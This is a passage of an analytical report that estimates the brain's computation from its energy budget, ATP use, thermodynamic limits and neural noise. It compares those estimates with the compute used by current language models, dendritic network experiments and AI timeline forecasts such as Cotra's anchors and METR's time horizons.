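The first row gives the most direct estimate. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) started from brain scans that measured the cortex's glucose consumption. At 30 ATP molecules per glucose molecule, the cortex uses 3.4×10^21 ATP molecules a minute and accounts for 44% of the brain's consumption. The rodent rate comes from *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. The figure in *Cytoskeletal Signaling* must be too high, because that much ATP would supply about 50 watts.

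If each molecular switch uses one ATP, the brain has enough energy for about 10^20 switches a second. Christiano was very confident that a brain needs at least ten ATP to do the work of one FLOP, which would limit the brain to the equivalent of about 10^19 FLOPs a second.

Molecules can also change shape without ATP, because heat constantly jostles them. But these changes reverse as readily as they happen, so a computation that has to make steady progress needs energy to keep it moving forward.

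### Where the energy goes

Most of the brain's ATP is already committed to other work. Lennie divided the cortex's energy as follows.

| Use | Share of cortical energy |
|---|---|
| Keeping neurons at their resting voltage | 28% |
| Keeping glia, the brain's support cells, at theirs | 10% |
| Pumping ions back after spikes | 13% |
| Calcium movements and recycling of transmitter | under 1% each |
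| Transport within cells, chemical signalling inside them and general upkeep | about 48% |

The energy for chemical computation inside the cell has to come from the last row. If the whole brain divides its energy in the same way, that row is about 6×10^19 ATP a second, and transport and upkeep use much of it.

A spike in a human cortical cell uses about 2.4×10^9 ATP. Just over half goes to the currents the spike sets off in other cells, a third to carrying it along the axon, and most of the rest to dendrites and transmitter. Lennie assumed 17,500 synapses per neuron, half of which fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. Each successful transmission therefore uses about 140,000 ATP on the receiving side.

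Newer measurements have changed some of these numbers. Early energy budgets based the energy of a spike on the squid giant axon, but *Synapses* explains that vertebrate axons waste less. According to the 2025 review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the sodium entering during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum, although recycling transmitter may take more energy than the budgets include. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, a 2026 review, still names synaptic transmission as the main use of energy. These corrections hardly affect the baseline estimate. Even if axons and dendrites used no energy to carry spikes, Lennie's estimate of the average rate the energy supply can sustain, 0.16 spikes per second, would less than double.

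Hard thinking also adds little to the brain's energy use. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review by Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain working on a demanding task uses 5% more energy than a resting one. The extra 5% is about 6×10^18 ATP molecules a second. Any molecular computation that starts only when people concentrate can use no more than this, unless other processes use less. But a resting brain is also busy, so the 5% does not limit computation that goes on all the time.

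### The energy neurons use per bit

Simon Laughlin and colleagues measured how much energy cells in the blowfly's eye use to transmit information. In 1998 they reported about 10^4 ATP molecules per bit at a chemical synapse, and 10^6 to 10^7 for spikes and other electrical signals. Carlsmith notes that these figures are 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. At the synapse's rate, the human brain's entire ATP supply would be enough to transmit about 10^16 bits per second.

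Two other calculations put neurons even further from the limit. In Sandberg's simple model, a network loses about one bit of information with each spike. At 10^11 spikes a second, the brain would erase 10^11 bits a second, about 11 orders of magnitude below its limit. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that the cortex uses only 0.1 watts for computation and 35 times as much for long-distance communication. It also estimates that this computation is about a hundred-millionth as efficient as the ideal.

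Two online essays disagree about whether engineers could build computers much more energy-efficient than the brain. *Brain Efficiency* argues that sending signals along wires dissipates energy in any irreversible machine, and that brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that computers need not use the brain's analogue methods. It compares an estimate of 6,000 electronvolts for an analogue eight-bit multiplication with a digital minimum of less than 0.32 electronvolts. The disagreement matters less than it seems for estimates of the brain's computation, because even the case for a highly efficient brain implies a modest amount. Twenty watts would power only 2×10^16 multiplications a second at 6,000 electronvolts each.

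These figures all concern electrical signals and synapses, and chemistry inside the cell could use much less energy per bit. Wolpert helped show that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. *Cytoskeletal Signaling* proposes that the enzyme CaMKII writes memories onto microtubules at one ATP per bit. It assumes 100 active enzyme units at each of 10^4 synapses per neuron, working 100 times a second, which gives 10^19 bits a second across the brain. At a more realistic one spike a second, the total would be 10^17, and writing that many bits would use less than 0.1% of the brain's ATP. Energy use therefore gives no reason to reject the proposal, though whether the evidence supports it is a separate question.

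The large amount of energy that communication uses is even an argument for computation inside neurons. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that, on a computer chip, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. It proposes that active dendrites could reduce the traffic between artificial neurons. Evolution may likewise have favoured neurons that compute more before sending a signal. This makes dendritic computation more likely, but that computation need not be complex, because a neuron could save a lot of energy by combining its inputs in a few simple steps.

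Adding up the energy that a cell's chemistry uses would test the idea more directly. Rasumov and De Schutter (2015), in *ATP consumption in molecular signaling of CA1 Hippocampus neurons*, began such a count with 2,000 reactions and more than 60 million possible feedback loops. They found that larger self-reinforcing loops use more ATP. A total for the whole cell would be more useful to a forecaster than a list of its reactions, because the total would put an upper limit on the number of steps those reactions can take.

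### How much precision noise leaves

Noise puts a different kind of limit on what happens inside a neuron. Ion channels open and close at random, so the current through a group of them fluctuates. If each of N channels is open with probability p, the typical fluctuation as a fraction of the average is:

relative noise = √((1 − p) / (p × N))

With channels open half the time, the noise is 10% for 100 channels and 1% for 10,000. Eight-bit precision in an electrical signal, or one part in 256, would take about 65,000 channels. Each further bit takes four times as many channels, and the cell has to use energy to pump back four times as many ions.

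Random variation also limits the precision of chemical signals. The number of calcium ions at a synapse, about 250, varies randomly by about 6%, which leaves roughly four bits of precision.

The strength of a synapse is similarly coarse, as far as anyone has measured. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated a minimum of 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 26 strengths. They did not estimate a maximum. If half of all spikes release no transmitter, a single spike is not enough for the receiving cell to distinguish even 26 strengths. By the formula for channels, with N as the number of spikes, reducing the error to one part in 26 takes about 680 spikes, or 11 minutes at one spike a second. A molecular detail that changes the strength of one synapse by 1% is therefore very unlikely to affect how the cell responds to any particular input.

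Small changes can still matter when many synapses share them, because averaging reduces noise. Carlsmith mentions that neurons in an owl's auditory system respond to differences in arrival time of less than ten microseconds, even though a spike lasts about a millisecond.

Because neurons are noisy, a program can store each voltage, concentration or weight in a few bits and use random numbers with the right spread in place of the exact fluctuations. Low precision does not limit the number of steps, however, so a neuron could still perform a very large number of four-bit operations. Noise also matters less for molecules with a few distinct states, such as the letters of RNA or an enzyme unit that either has a phosphate group or lacks one. Noise is therefore good evidence against hidden precision in voltages and concentrations, but weak evidence against the molecular memories that Gallistel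 proposes.

### What each ceiling would mean for a forecast

The delays below assume that the measured growth rates hold and that there is nothing extra to learn. They also assume that one FLOP is enough to reproduce one step, or one bit in the last row.

| Assumption | Ceiling (FLOP/s) | Multiplier | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step erases one bit at the Landauer limit | 7×10^21 | 7 million | 7 years |
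| Each step erases eight bits | 9×10^20 | 900,000 | 6 years |
| Each step uses one ATP | 1.3×10^20 | 130,000 | 5 years |
| Each step uses ten ATP | 1.3×10^19 | 13,000 | 4 years |
| Each bit takes as much energy as at a blowfly synapse | 1.3×10^16 | 13 | 1 year |

These figures are limits rather than best guesses, since each assumes the brain uses all its energy for computation. The ATP rows are the most useful for judging molecular proposals, because they allow for chemistry far more efficient than electrical signalling. The last row would apply only if no computation inside a neuron uses less energy than synaptic transmission.

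### Estimates above the ceiling

The next table compares the larger brain estimates with the Landauer ceiling of 7×10^21 and the ceiling of 1.3×10^20 for one ATP per step. It includes the 10^13 operations per second in each neuron that *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites for light-emitting protein fibres. The power column shows the minimum power a computer would need if each operation erased one bit.

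| Estimate | Operations per second | Minimum power | Above the ATP ceiling? | Above the Landauer ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla, chemical computations | 10^17 | 0.3 milliwatts | no | no |
| Leaky memory model, updated when spikes arrive, all neurons | 4×10^17 | 1 milliwatt | no | no |
| Kurzweil, detailed neurons | 10^19 | 0.03 watts | no | no |
| Seven-layer network, pyramidal cells only | 2.4×10^20 | 0.7 watts | yes | no |
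| Dettmers, and Tuszyński's microtubule count | 10^21 | 3 watts | yes | no |
| Seven-layer network, all neurons | 2×10^21 | 6 watts | yes | no |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell compartments | 10^22 | 30 watts | yes | yes |
| Thagard, as published | 10^23 | 300 watts | yes | yes |
| Protein fibres | 10^24 | 3 kilowatts | yes | yes |
| Hameroff, tubulin switches | 10^27 | 3 megawatts | yes | yes |
| Markram, molecular detail | 4×10^29 | 1.2 gigawatts | yes | yes |

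The ceilings apply to steps taken in the brain, so they do not limit how many steps an ordinary computer would need to match a quantum search, which does the same work in far fewer steps. For the other proposals, an estimate above the Landauer ceiling is very unlikely to be the amount of computation an AI system needs to perform the brain's tasks.

The same figure can still be a correct estimate of the computation a simulation needs. Sandberg considers running a Hodgkin–Huxley model for every synapse, which takes about 10^21 FLOP/s. At eight erased bits per FLOP, even an ideal computer would need more than 20 watts. Real synapses use less power because moving ions produce the currents that a computer has to calculate.

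## What AI systems built from simple units show

Large AI models consist of units far simpler than neurons. A typical unit applies one fixed function to the weighted sum of its inputs, with no branches and no chemistry. The models also use a mechanism called attention to compare the words in a text, but this too is mostly multiplying and adding. The abilities of these models therefore test whether AI needs the complexity inside neurons.

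### Running a large model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter in use takes about one multiplication and one addition per token, so:

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Many models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The parameters in that part are called the active parameters.

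OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, but the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually do. One of the strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active, according to a news report on its release, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters for a smaller Korean model, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 8.59 billion for a smaller Japanese one. The table assumes 60 tokens a second, about the speed of the model Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from.

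| Model | FLOP/s | How far below 10^15 | How far below 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, 8.59 billion parameters | 10^12 | 1,000 times | 1 billion times |
| A.X K2 | 4×10^12 | 250 times | 250 million times |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.2×10^13 | 80 times | 80 million times |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at five tokens a second | 10^12 | 1,000 times | 1 billion times |
| An imaginary model with a trillion active parameters | 1.2×10^14 | 8 times | 8 million times |

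At five tokens a second, which is close to human reading speed, Kimi uses a thousandth of the baseline's central value and a ten-thousandth of the 10^16 FLOP/s that Cotra assumed for a transformative model. The lowest estimate of the number of synapses in the brain is about 36 times the number of parameters in Kimi.

The formula leaves out attention, which takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. Even if attention multiplied Kimi's total by ten, the model would use only about an eighth of 10^15 FLOP/s.

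Kimi's scores suggest that the best closed models do not need to be vastly larger than Kimi. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Kimi scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi did less well on a leaderboard based on 17,500 real work sessions, ranking 13th overall and first among open-weight models.

### Training compute and Cotra's anchors

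Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model. The Japanese model learned from 10.5 trillion tokens, so its training took:

6 × 8.59×10^9 × 10.5×10^12 = 5×10^23 FLOP

The Korean developers planned to train for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Each chip can perform about 2.2×10^15 FLOP/s, and large training runs typically achieve perhaps 40% of that, so the planned run would use about 3×10^24 FLOP.

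Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. The companies with the largest training runs of 2026 have not published how much computation they used, but another year of growth at the measured rate of 3.6 times per year would put those runs at about 2×10^27 FLOP.

| Training run or anchor | FLOP |
|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, 8.59 billion parameters | 5×10^23 |
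| One brain for 32 years at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 |
| A.X K2 | about 3×10^24 |
| Largest runs of 2026, extrapolated | about 2×10^27 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10^28 |
| One brain for 32 years at 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^30 |
| Cotra's short-horizon anchor | 10^31 |
| Cotra's medium-horizon anchor | 3×10^34 |

Cotra set her anchors in terms of the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have improved threefold each year since then, the largest runs of 2026 are worth about 10^30 FLOP in her terms. They are well past the lifetime anchor and about ten times short of the short-horizon one, but still 30,000 times short of the medium-horizon anchor, where the median of her forecast fell. (The trend from a round 10^23 FLOP in 2020 gives a total several times lower.)

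The comparison with a single brain depends heavily on the multiplier. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the largest runs used as much arithmetic as 2,000 people do in 32 years, but if it performs 10^21 FLOP/s, they used 1/500 of what one person does in that time.

### What the models can do

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

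The price of an answer gives a rough upper limit on the computation behind it, even if the model's size is secret. Suppose a developer charges $3 for a model's solution to a problem that would take a mathematician eight hours. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s rents for about $3 an hour, so if the price covers the hardware rental, the answer takes at most about 4×10^18 FLOP. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would use about 3×10^19 FLOP in eight hours, roughly eight times as much. At 10^21 FLOP/s, the brain would use about eight million times as much as the model.

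AI systems are less reliable at controlling bodies. Many physical jobs that people find easy, such as tidying an unfamiliar room, are still hard for robots.

### From performance to task cost

The sceptical argument about high multipliers is that if a network of simple units performs a task with a certain amount of computation, that amount is enough for the task, whatever happens inside neurons. In the $3 answer example, the model needs less arithmetic than a brain does for the same day's work, according to the baseline estimate. A multiplier of a million might be right for simulating the mathematician's neurons, but it would not increase the computation needed to solve the problem.

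This reasoning is sound for each task a model performs, but it does not extend to other tasks. Pocket calculators have outperformed people at long division since the 1970s using almost no computation, but that was no reason to conclude that vision or conversation would be just as easy. Mathematical proof might be another such task, difficult for people because the brain did not evolve to do it.

That reply is weaker for current models than it was for calculators, because current models can do a much wider range of things. The same network that proves theorems can also write software, hold a conversation and describe a photograph. Human brains do language and vision well and devote large areas to them. A defender of high multipliers now has to say which abilities still depend on computation inside neurons. The best candidates are movement and learning from little experience.

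One argument that computation inside neurons matters for controlling movement comes from the honeybee. A bee has about a million neurons, so at the baseline's 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, its brain would perform 10^10 FLOP/s. A single AI chip can perform 100,000 times as many, yet engineers have not built a robot that flies, forages and finds its way home as well as a bee. At the seven-layer network's 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, the bee's brain would perform 2×10^16 FLOP/s, 20 times as many as the chip, and the lack of such a robot would be less surprising.

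The gap has simpler explanations. Bees inherit most of their behaviour from a very long evolutionary search, and a robot's motors and sensors are much worse than a bee's body. A language model that controls a robot also learns mainly from text, which contains little about how to move a joint, and it may respond too slowly to correct a fall. If larger networks of simple units keep improving at physical tasks as engineers collect more data on movement, rich units are probably unnecessary, but the case for them becomes stronger if progress stops despite plenty of data and computation.

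### Why people need less data

People learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of 20, or roughly 300 million tokens. The Japanese model was trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, 35,000 times as many. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for another model. Other developers' methods of dividing text into tokens would put that figure at more than 15 trillion, at least 50,000 times what the person takes in.

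Richer neurons could explain why the brain needs so little data if each one extracts more from every example, but other explanations are at least as plausible. In *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) attribute it to evolutionary "pre-training", which gives animals innate abilities such as detecting threats. Some of these researchers work at Cortical Labs, a company that builds computers from living neurons, so they have no obvious reason to understate what neurons can do.

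*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), an essay by an independent researcher, makes a similar case from AI. Convolutional networks learned to recognise objects from much less data than later designs needed, though their units were just as simple. They needed less data because their connections already reflected how images work.

People also take in much more than text. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. Over 20 years of waking life, that is about 4×10^15 bits, or about 20 times as many as the Japanese model's training text contains at 17 bits per token. Vision cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people blind from birth learn language and physics well.

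A brain may also do more computation per word than an AI model does in training. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6×10^23 FLOP in its first 20 years, or 3×10^15 for every word it hears or reads. Training Kimi takes about 6×10^11 FLOP per token. Much of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and other work, but even a hundredth of it would be dozens of times more per word than Kimi's training uses per token. So the brain could be using more computation to learn from less data, even without any multiplier.

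If the trade works in general, developers can reverse it and use more data to save computation. Text is plentiful, and in mathematics a program can generate new problems and check the answers. Data on physical movement is harder to collect, so a robot may have to learn more from each attempt, which could take more computation. A higher estimate of the brain's computation would matter most for forecasts about skills for which data is hard to collect.

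### Why the brain needs less energy

In *Local processors*, Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) contrast the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that large AI systems draw. They suggest active dendrites account for some of the difference.

Much of this contrast disappears for a single conversation, because a data centre serves many users at once. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s draws about 700 watts, so Kimi's 1.2×10^13 FLOP/s would take about 9 watts at full efficiency. Chips run well below full speed when generating text, and at 10% efficiency it would take about 90 watts. The difference is much larger for training, where 2×10^27 FLOP at 40% efficiency on the same chips takes about a terawatt-hour. That is nearly 300,000 times the energy a brain uses in 20 years, although millions of people can then use the trained model.

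Low energy use is also poor evidence for a high FLOP/s estimate. Hu and colleagues argue that dendrites save energy by letting fewer neurons be active at a time. Fewer active neurons send fewer signals, so the saving could just as well mean that the brain performs fewer operations. They add that the saving would not automatically carry over to ordinary AI chips, which do the same dense arithmetic even when most of the numbers are zero.

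### Artificial networks with dendrites

If brains are efficient because their units are richer, giving artificial networks richer units should help. The best-known attempt is described in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). Each artificial neuron follows the subunit model, with several dendrites that each receive 16 pixels of an image.

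In tests on handwritten characters, pictures of clothes and small colour photographs, the dendritic networks matched the best ordinary network's accuracy with 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters, and their best accuracy was slightly higher. They also handled noisy images better, as well as training that presented one class at a time.

Most of the saving comes from the wiring. The character images have 784 pixels, so a fully connected unit has 784 weights, 49 times as many as a dendrite's 16. Each dendrite is an ordinary artificial unit, and Chavlis and Poirazi describe the whole design as a kind of sparse network, in which most possible connections are missing. Some randomly wired sparse networks nearly matched its results. The fully connected networks were also a weak baseline for photographs, which convolutional networks have handled much better for over a decade.

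Using fewer parameters did not reduce the computation in practice, because the software computed changes for all possible connections and then cancelled those that did not exist, which took extra FLOP. The networks also trained on the same images as the networks they were compared with, so the experiment did not test whether dendrites let a network learn from fewer examples. Hu and colleagues mention a more relevant result, a vision system modelled on the eye's wiring that matched a standard design at classifying motion with 90% less training data. Here too, the designers built in structure that suited the task.

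Other groups report savings on specific problems. Islam, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Dendritic Computing with Multi-Gate Ferroelectric Field-Effect Transistors*, designed a transistor that imitates dendrites and found, in simulation, that networks of them beat networks with about 17 times as many weights. *Avoiding Catastrophe*, from 2022, tested networks that had to learn several tasks at once. A network with active dendrites far outperformed an ordinary one with 500,000 more parameters, and enlarging the ordinary network further did not close the gap. This is the clearest claim that a larger network of simple units cannot replace dendrites. But the result applies to a basic three-layer design, and language models now learn a huge variety of tasks in a single network without dendrites.

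*Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) reports a similar advantage over transformers, the design behind most language models. Both kinds of network had to infer a numerical rule from examples in their input. With 30 variables, three of the six transformers failed completely, and with 40 or more all six failed, even after five times the usual training, while the dendritic network kept working. But the dendrites had a built-in learning procedure, whereas the transformers had to learn one during training. A standard statistical formula solves the same kind of problem with very little arithmetic.

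### Whether the gains last in larger networks

The evidence so far suggests that the advantage of branching trees over ordinary networks shrinks as the networks get larger. Jones and colleagues found that their trees beat ordinary networks with the same number of parameters, but only until performance levelled off in the larger networks.

In a larger test, Safaai and colleagues replaced two layers of the image classifier AlexNet, which have about 54 million weights, with 4,096 dendritic neurons and a smaller group of inhibitory ones. After training, the replacement kept only 1.4 million parameters. The modified network was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary sparse network of about the same size, but less accurate than the original AlexNet. Retraining the original layers also lowered their accuracy, so dendrites were not the only cause of the loss. Removing most of the weights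 from the ordinary layers and retraining the rest worked about as well as using dendrites.

The dendritic version saved parameters only in the finished network, because during training the program had to store a much larger set of possible connections and select from them. In smaller networks, point neurons with the same number of connections were substantially more accurate than dendritic trees on very noisy images.

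Brain-like wiring alone can reduce the number of connections a modern AI model needs. *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs* (2025) tested brain-like patterns of connections without dendrites. On two of three translation datasets, a transformer that ended training with 5% of its connections outperformed the fully connected version. The paper also tested the method on language models with up to a billion parameters.

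No one has published a test of dendritic units in a model close to the size of a leading language model. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, and Kimi has nearly 50,000 times as many. Chavlis and Poirazi propose adding dendrites to transformers but did not test this. Hu and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the idea, accept that networks of point neurons still perform best on large vision and language tests. They also say that learning rules based on local signals, like those proposed for dendrites, have not yet matched the standard training method on such tests. Dendrites might still help in large models, but if they did so by reducing the number of parameters needed, AI would need less computation and forecasts would move earlier.

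### Forecasts that leave out the brain

Most of the prominent forecasts of 2025 and 2026 start from what AI systems can already do. The evaluation group METR provided the most influential measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. They then tested AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve:

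P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that it was doubling closer to every four months in 2024 and 2025.

A forecaster can extend this trend to whatever task length seems sufficient. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is about four years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one. The calculation does not use the brain's FLOP/s. Its weak points are the choice of target and the assumption that success on tidy software tasks carries over to other work.

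The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, relies heavily on time horizons in its newer AI Futures Model. The model projects how much effective compute developers will have, estimates when that will be enough to automate coding, and then calculates how much automated coders would speed up further research. It uses measurements of AI progress to estimate the training requirement, instead of the biological anchors that Cotra used.

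The choice of target can shift such a forecast as much as a brain multiplier does. For AI progress at the speed of the original scenario, the project's older model gives a horizon at 80% reliability of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and the newer one gives about a year. The difference is four doublings, or 16 to 28 months. In Cotra's model at measured growth rates, a multiplier of 25 adds 17 months if the amount to learn stays the same. The project also found that measurable progress through the end of 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace its scenario predicted.

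Epoch AI's direct approach keeps Cotra's comparison between required and affordable compute but estimates the requirement from language models. As models grow, their error in predicting text falls towards a minimum that no model can beat. The remaining gap determines how much text an ideal judge would need to tell the model's writing from a person's:

tokens needed = ln(odds) / gap per token

With a gap of 0.1, a judge needs about 46 tokens to tell a model from a human at odds of 100 to 1. To pass for human over 10,000 tokens, a model would need a gap about 200 times smaller. Under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, the gap shrinks by only about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute, so this would take about 15 more orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI therefore treats the result as an upper limit and adjusts it because human judges are far from ideal.

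Brain estimates can still influence these forecasts indirectly. Someone who thinks human abilities need 10^21 FLOP/s has a reason to expect the trend in time horizons to level off before AI matches people. So far the trend has continued in models that appear to use far less than that.

Forecasters can also use an estimate of the brain's computation to work out how many human-level AI workers the available chips could run once such AI arrives. Ten million chips at 10^15 FLOP/s each could run ten million workers if each worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the baseline estimate for a brain, but only ten if each needs 10^21. At full efficiency, the same chips could run about 800 million copies of Kimi at 60 tokens a second each. As AI systems take over more kinds of work, forecasters can measure the computation each kind takes and have less need to infer it from neurons.
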